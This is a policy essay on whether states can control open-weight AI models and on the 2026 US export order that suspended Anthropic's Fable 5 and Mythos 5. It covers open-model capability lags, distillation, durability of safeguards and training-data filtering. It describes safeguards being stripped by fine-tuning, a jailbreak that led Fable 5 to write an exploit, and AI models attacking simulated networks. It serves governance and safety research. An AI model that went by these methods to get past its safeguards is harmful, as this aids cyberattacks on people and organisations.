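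If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 35 and ends with 96, then 9 kilograms are missing and the operator has to explain where they went. This accounting is imprecise. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. But stealing plutonium does reduce the amount left at the plant.

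The same sum is useless for weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing is missing. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a file is a particular model but cannot rule out other copies, so a government that seized every copy it knew about could not tell whether any remained.

Mistral Large 4 shows how easily an open-weight model can be copied. The French company Mistral offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. The model has about 1,050 billion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which many universities and companies have, can transfer them in about 14 minutes.

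Mistral could delete the file from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish models, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model can no longer watch for misuse, correct weak safeguards, choose its users or withdraw the model. Licences are a poor substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

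The same permanence is a large part of the appeal. A bank or a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier can change the model or cut off access. AISI counts this among the benefits, along with safety research that requires access to the weights. Publication also helps governments, which need a company's cooperation to examine a hosted model thoroughly but can download an open one and test it as much as they like. The owner has little reason to worry that inspectors will learn too much, a concern that ruined many arms treaties, because the weights are already available to everyone.

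### From a copy to a working service

To run Mistral Large 4 at a reasonable speed, a user has to hold all the weights in the memory of AI chips. At one byte per parameter, that takes at least fourteen 80-gigabyte chips, plus some room for the text the model is processing. Newer chips have more memory, and the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight. Mistral also offers a compressed version, which would just fit on seven 80-gigabyte chips if compression halved the file.

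This is too much for a home computer, but a criminal gang could afford it. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, fourteen cost about $1,000 a day. AISI estimated that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's hosted model Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. At $1.19 each, 10,000 attempts would cost about $12,000.

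Serving an open-weight model to a whole country takes many chips. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for each token, so at the usual two operations per parameter it needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose that 100 million people each use 50,000 tokens a day, as they might if the model did office work for them. If each chip delivers 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the service needs about 30,000 chips. A government can find out who owns these chips and who pays for their electricity.

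A state that can no longer control who copies a model therefore still has considerable influence over its mass use. How much this helps depends on what the state fears. The number of chips matters if it worries that a rival's economy will run on the model, but controlling the large data centres will not be enough to prevent a single successful attack on a water company.

### How far behind the open models are

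Publication matters less if open models are much weaker than closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the two using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

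The method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it plausibly matches the closed model, given the uncertainty in both scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Epoch AI also thinks its figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on tests that developers cannot see in advance, and companies sometimes don't release their best closed models.

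Many of the fears about open models concern hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Zhipu in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The network result is less certain because it comes from only a few simulations, which had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

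These models were catching up with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. In July the institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

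| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks completed, out of ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Exploits that gave full control of the program, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

A short lag can evidently go with a wide gap in ability if the leaders have just made a large advance. However, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions of those models refuse much of this work, while Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of it, so the gap for an ordinary criminal is probably narrower than the table suggests. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the model's weights.

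### Learning from a rival's answers

The lag is surprisingly short given how much less the companies behind open models spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. One explanation is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

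Distillation can work with fairly little data. Researchers have transferred much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI illustrates the limits of distillation with the smaller models trained on R1's output. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9 per cent, though it solved 83.9 per cent of an easier set. Narrow skills therefore transfer much more easily than broad ability.

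Epoch AI guesses in its essay that distillation lets a developer reach broad ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It admits that the evidence is patchy, because different studies measure savings in data, in model size or on a few favoured tests. The developer also has to let its model learn by trial and error, which takes additional compute and equipment.

The Decoder, a news site about AI, suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does well in general but poorly at hacking. This would make sense if closed models refuse to produce the hacking examples an imitator needs, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much the company relied on other models.

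If distillation accounts for much of the progress, companies and governments can lengthen the lag without restricting open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October 2026, including one that stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. A company could go further and sell its best model only to customers it trusts, though it would lose the others. The lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their models. Meta once argued that open models were the way forward but later moved away from them, while Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek's success. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all stopped publishing next year, open models would fall much further behind, even though copying a model's files would be as easy as it is now.

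### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers usually train a finished model to decline dangerous requests. This training changes the model's behavior much more than its knowledge, and someone with the weights can often undo it very cheaply by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened to people who fine-tuned a model for ordinary purposes.

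Figures for unmodified models can therefore mislead. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, which it calls the best measured result for an open model. That is useful protection against a casual user, but it gives much less assurance about someone who intends to alter the model first. Mistral accepts that the model could make real attacks easier.

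Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. For several years they mainly adjusted finished models, with poor results. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two methods whose inventors had reported good resistance to fine-tuning. Small changes to the attack's setup, sometimes only a different random starting point, defeated them.

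A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models did much worse than an ordinary one on questions about such weapons and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models were still substantially resistant to relearning it after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen.

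A government could fund a much larger attack than this one. The models were trained on about 550 billion tokens, so even the longest attack used roughly one two-thousandth of the original compute. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance by connecting them to a search engine. Filtering would therefore hinder someone who relies on the model for expertise more than someone who already has the right documents.

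In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual words and phrases rather than whole documents, as O'Brien's team had done, and so lost less useful material. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but all their models were small by current standards.

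Filtering training data suits biological weapons because the dangerous texts are a small and fairly separate part of the data. Hacking is much harder to isolate because a model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the skill it needs to exploit one. A developer that removed this skill would have a worse programming assistant to sell. The overlap makes the two uses hard to distinguish, both inside the model and for an outside inspector. AISI concludes that no current method guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk.

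All this research also assumes that the developer wants the safeguard to last. A government can require filtering from companies under its jurisdiction, but a company elsewhere can publish an unfiltered model, and users can then choose either model.

### How much skill travels with the file

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that making nuclear weapons depends on skills that each new maker has to relearn. This argument mostly doesn't apply to running a finished model, because the weights already contain the results of the developers' skill and the instructions for loading them are public. Spreading a very large model over many chips takes some skill, but many engineers have it, and anyone who doesn't can pay a hosting company to do the work.

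The skill needed to modify a model depends on the change. Weakening its refusals takes little skill, as the accidents that Özcan and colleagues mention suggest. Making it substantially better at a hard task is much more demanding, because somebody has to collect good examples, design exercises and notice when a higher test score doesn't reflect real improvement. So a group that can remove a safeguard may still be unable to add an ability that the developer never gave the model.

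The argument is strongest for training a new frontier model. The weights record the result of training but not how the developer achieved it, and most publishers keep their training data and much of their code secret. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Similarly, Khariton's staff had to redo the calculations for a bomb they were copying. But the companies' spending is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also experiment to find something new, and the figures do not separate that from rediscovering what others already know.

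AI developers also need only months to relearn what they have to, whereas bomb-makers needed years. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors had their own within months. Knowing that something is possible evidently helps a lot, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected with the bomb. Researchers also change jobs and talk to one another, and an AI experiment is much quicker to repeat than a nuclear test.

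If every leading developer stopped publishing model weights, the models already released would remain available, and many people could run and alter them. Far fewer people have the skill to make the next models, so a state that wants to influence open-weight models has most to gain from dealing with the companies that make them.

A model can supply some of the skill its user would otherwise need, as well as its maker's skill, which is a further complication that bomb-making did not have. Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly defended network once someone gives it a way in, and its user may not know how to do this alone. Attacks like Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of one plant's machinery, and the tests on simulated networks are not evidence that an open model could carry out such an attack.

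### What a state can do before and after publication

Most of a state's options come before publication, but some remain afterwards.

| When | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Require developers to test for dangerous abilities, including after deliberate fine-tuning | Foreign developers may not comply |
| Before release | Require them to filter the training data | Works poorly where harmful and useful knowledge overlap |
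| Before release | Make developers liable for serious harm | Victims must trace the harm to the model, and the developer must be able to pay |
| At release | Have developers open the model in stages | The final stage is still irreversible |
| After release | Regulate companies that host models on a large scale | Private users with a few chips escape |
| After release | Stop official bodies from buying a model, or punish its developer | Existing copies keep working |
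| After release | Repair the weaknesses that a model could exploit | Slow, and the harm may not be one that anyone can patch |

A useful test before release has to account for how others may modify the model later. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even this version was weaker than o3, which OpenAI already sold through a hosted service, so the company judged that publication would add little danger. OpenAI made this judgement itself, and it compared the model with those available at the time. The same reasoning can therefore justify a series of releases that each add a little more danger.

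Liability would give companies a reason to take such tests seriously without a regulator having to specify each one. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made large developers partly answerable for modified versions of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A European directive that countries must apply from December 2026 makes software makers pay for damage caused by defects in their products, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive was not written for open-weight AI, and courts would have to decide whether a model counts as defective when a stranger has deliberately removed a safeguard. Liability also does little to deter a company with no assets in the country where the harm occurs.

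Staged release gives outsiders time to examine a model while the developer can still decide against releasing it in full. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions as it learned how people used the smaller ones. The stages have since become much shorter. Mistral released its weights 23 days after its preview. Moonshot planned an interval of 11 days for Kimi K3, and the British and American institutes published their findings four days before the weights were due, after running only a selection of their tests. Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system, in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has shown to be safe. What is learned between stages could then determine whether a release goes ahead, provided that somebody had the authority to block it.

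After a model's weights are published, a government can still regulate the hosting companies through which most people use large models. It can tell them to check who their biggest customers are, keep safeguards switched on or drop a particular model, much as the American chip rule of November 2026 made data-centre operators investigate their customers. Mistral's own licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to Large 4. If a private company expects to enforce that condition, a state with courts and inspectors can presumably enforce conditions too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that developers lose control once they publish, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

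The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders some warning, which is the main lesson AISI draws from it. Suppose organisations use the best closed models to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and each month repair a fifth of those that remain. After four months, 41 per cent would be left for an open model to find, and after seven months, 21 per cent, so three more months of lag would roughly halve the number. These repairs protect people from every copy of the model at once, just as patches made EternalBlue useless against updated computers. No comparable repair exists against someone who wants help with a biological weapon, although vaccines, better ventilation and screening of DNA orders would reduce the harm.

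### American, European and Chinese choices

American policy has favoured open-weight models under two presidents, for somewhat different reasons. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip sales and required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open weights entirely, so a developer could have published those same weights without a licence. The Trump administration dropped the rule and declared support for American open models.

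The US government maintained that policy in August 2026, when officials told AI companies that a new programme for testing advanced models would leave out open-weight ones, including those from China. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* explains that the programme was voluntary. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exclusion would last "at least for now". The exclusion is odd as safety policy, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw. It is easier to understand as industrial policy. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted to support American open models and said that a regulatory regime would strangle development.

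Other officials wanted restrictions. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a general one. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. Both companies face cheaper Chinese competition, so their warnings coincide with their interests. Many of the letter's supporters also have an interest in the positions they take, because they sell access to open models or the chips that run them.

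Zhou found that, by October, the government had neither imposed a general ban nor put the developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Washington was relying on limits on official purchases, while American companies made their models harder to imitate. That August, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had also left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The government spent the summer arguing about four or five different policies, which suggests it thought the technology left it a choice.

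The European Union regulates the developer and treats openness as one consideration. Under the AI Act, companies that publish general-purpose models under a free licence are exempt from some duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's code of practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model once it is released, so it concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release.

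Mistral Large 4 will test how this works. With 52 billion active parameters, it would cross the threshold after training on about 32 trillion tokens, and Alibaba had already used 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. According to news.at, Mistral's documents do not show how it classifies the model. If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral must assess and reduce serious risks from the model, even though it can no longer change the copies on other people's machines. If not, Mistral may still lose the benefits that the Act gives to freely licensed models, because it restricts hosting. Europe also has reason not to be too strict, because Mistral is its leading developer and France regards open models as a way to depend less on foreign companies.

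China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with abilities that might emerge in advanced systems. The security assessments for chatbots offered in China have not stopped DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu from publishing powerful models for the rest of the world. Publishing models suits companies that are short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. It has also made Chinese models popular abroad.

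Because Chinese companies publish the most capable open models, Beijing could slow the spread of such models considerably by telling a handful of companies to keep their next weights private. Washington and Brussels lack that option. Observers were already asking in 2025 whether Beijing might do this to protect strategic interests, and Alibaba has since shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. Such an order would not recall models already released, such as Kimi K3, and American or European developers might fill part of the gap. There is no technical barrier to giving the order, but the Chinese government has so far judged that openness serves it better.

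## The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026

A developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model after release, unlike an open-weight model, and a government can try to order the developer to do so. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government both restricted access to the same family of models.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The general-purpose model was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Dodge and Hochberg, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. People had checked only about 198 of the findings by hand.

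Anthropic gave a group of organisations, called Project Glasswing, access to the model so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first members, along with more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 more. Members could send requests to the model but did not hold its weights. For example, Amazon's cloud business ran it in one region, northern Virginia, for customers on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

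Government tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell, although such claims can also bring a company publicity. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that the model scored 57.2 on a hacking test called ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model and 21.4 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. The restriction limited independent researchers to studying the public models.

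### Three days on general release

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. American and British officials reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts of what followed conflict. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source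 familiar with the company said that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing about a national security threat before then. But Fortune also relays a report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow, so the company seems to have known about the complaint before it received a formal order.

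That order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the evening of Friday 12 June. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

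Lutnick had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic could carry one out within hours because its models were hosted, but a shutdown was the obvious way to comply because the company had to act immediately and had no nationality checks. Banks check their customers' identities, and an AI company with enough notice could do the same. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that cutting everyone off may have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

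### What was the export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia will get it. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

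It was also unclear what Anthropic would be exporting. Dodge and Hochberg could not tell whether the controls covered the models, their use or both. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, including some who were needed to repair the safeguards. A control on outputs could cover particular answers, such as a working exploit, if they counted as information necessary to develop something already subject to export controls, but it would not obviously justify stopping a Canadian from using the model to draft a contract.

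Only a control on access explains what happened to customers, but the legal case for such a control is the weakest. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members doubted it already had that power.

The department's best argument may be distillation, since a rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled person can, with a lot of work, recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export. The possibility of copying a model from its answers may therefore not be enough to make access to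 it an export either.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked for the evidence and the criteria for restoring access. Neither action helped users in the meantime, because Anthropic had complied before raising its objections.

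### The terms of return

The two models came back separately.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | General public |
| 12 June | Suspended for all customers | Suspended for all customers |
| 26 June | Approved American organisations and their foreign employees | Still suspended |
| 30 June | Controls lifted; talks continued on access for other partners | Controls lifted; worldwide access returned the next day |

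In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

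In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, a share of its computing power for their research and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. It also said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones, so officials kept some influence over access after the formal controls ended.

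Ten days before the letter, the government had promised a voluntary system in an executive order of 2 June. The order invited developers to share advanced models with officials up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI had already agreed in June, without a letter, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

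### A standard that no model can meet

Dodge and Hochberg object that if a jailbreak is reason enough to withdraw a model, no leading language model can meet the standard, because all of them are relatively easy to jailbreak. Anthropic disputes that Fable 5 was easy to jailbreak, since testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. But the company agrees that perfect resistance is probably impossible, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that such a standard would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

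Anthropic also tested whether the jailbreak had revealed capabilities that other models lacked. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

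These tests do not fully resolve the government's concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model behind different safeguards, so a more general jailbreak could have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Officials had reason to ask whether Amazon's technique would extend to more dangerous tasks, even if the first examples were harmless. Their public statements do not settle that question. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on a risk assessment and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

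The department lifted the controls even though the new classifier did not make Fable 5 immune to jailbreaks. It evidently accepted a lower standard than the one Dodge and Hochberg criticise, but it never said what its own standard was.

An imperfect safeguard is more useful on a hosted model than on an open-weight one, where an attacker can switch it off. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the operator closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The attacker can open more accounts, but the operator can look for patterns among them and update the filter for everyone at once.

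### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government. In late 2025 and early 2026 it had quarrelled with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, over how the armed forces could use Claude. The department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

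On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage the armed forces. Anthropic challenged the decision in court on 9 March, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the department was apparently trying to punish the company and intimidate others, and notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time. That use is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model endangered the armed forces.

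Rozenshtein calls the label legally dubious and wrote on 15 June that Anthropic was still fighting it in court. A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* says that a federal judge, apparently in this case, found that the company had probably faced retaliation for its speech. Hegseth took the export order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon.

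In this dispute the government wanted Claude to do more than Anthropic would allow, whereas in June it wanted fewer people to have access. The June demand was much easier to enforce because Anthropic only had to switch off access. To get a model that would help with a forbidden task, the department needed Anthropic's cooperation or a different supplier. It could also have downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it without asking anyone. Anthropic's refusal therefore gave the company influence over military uses of Claude, but much less over military uses of AI in general, because the department could buy from a competitor.

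### Allies without a switch

People outside the United States lost access because of a dispute that did not involve their governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but this did not give the British government a say in whether British users could keep the model. Axios reported that the withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Two days after the order, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that India needed AI under its own control.

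In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. The evidence supports him, since the order covered every foreign country and American customers lost the models too. But a foreign electricity company that relied on Fable 5 to check its software would still have lost access, so its government has to plan for another interruption, whatever the motive for the first.

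*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the dilemma of states that have no frontier developer. Depending on foreign companies is a serious weakness if these models become important for defending power grids and other critical infrastructure, but building an equivalent takes enormous capital and scarce chips. Open-weight models are the obvious fallback, because no foreign government can switch them off. On ExploitBench, however, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and the two models that ranked between them were both American.

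An ally has options between complete independence and complete trust. It could keep an open model ready for emergencies, spread its contracts among several suppliers or bargain for guaranteed notice before losing access. Some allies also have leverage. The United States, for example, depends on Dutch machines to make advanced chips. Segal warns that heavy-handed treatment of American AI companies could make other countries distrust American technology. That risk gives Washington a reason to guarantee notice.

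### Who made the decisive choice?

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that frontier developers can alter global security faster than governments can write rules, and that developers' decisions about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from nuclear and biological weapons. They think states have lost some of their primacy over dual-use technology and are unlikely to regain it. They cite Mythos Preview as an example of a more restrictive release.

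The April release fits their argument well. The model's abilities gave Anthropic a reason for caution but did not determine its response, and no official had to approve what it chose. Another company might have published the weights or told nobody about the model. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public because it believed new safeguards had made this acceptable, although the underlying model was at least as capable as the April one.

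In June, though, the US government removed a model from the world market in one evening, under existing law and with no consultation between departments. A state that can do this still has primacy over companies in its territory. Shaw and colleagues' argument is stronger on speed and expertise. Lutnick acted only after the release, in response to a private company's report, and Anthropic's engineers had to build the remedy.

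Politics also influenced how the government used its power. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, and OpenAI received a request where Anthropic had received an order. Anthropic's bad relations with the administration could explain the difference. If the officials' account is accurate, so could the company's refusal to pause.

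Lutnick's order could work only because Anthropic had not published its models' weights. If the company had published them on 9 June, a letter three days later could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but users abroad could have kept running the copies they had. Even for hosted models, such an order restricts access to an ability only until someone else publishes a model that has it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) therefore argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls, though they think it can improve domestic AI regulation without stifling competition.
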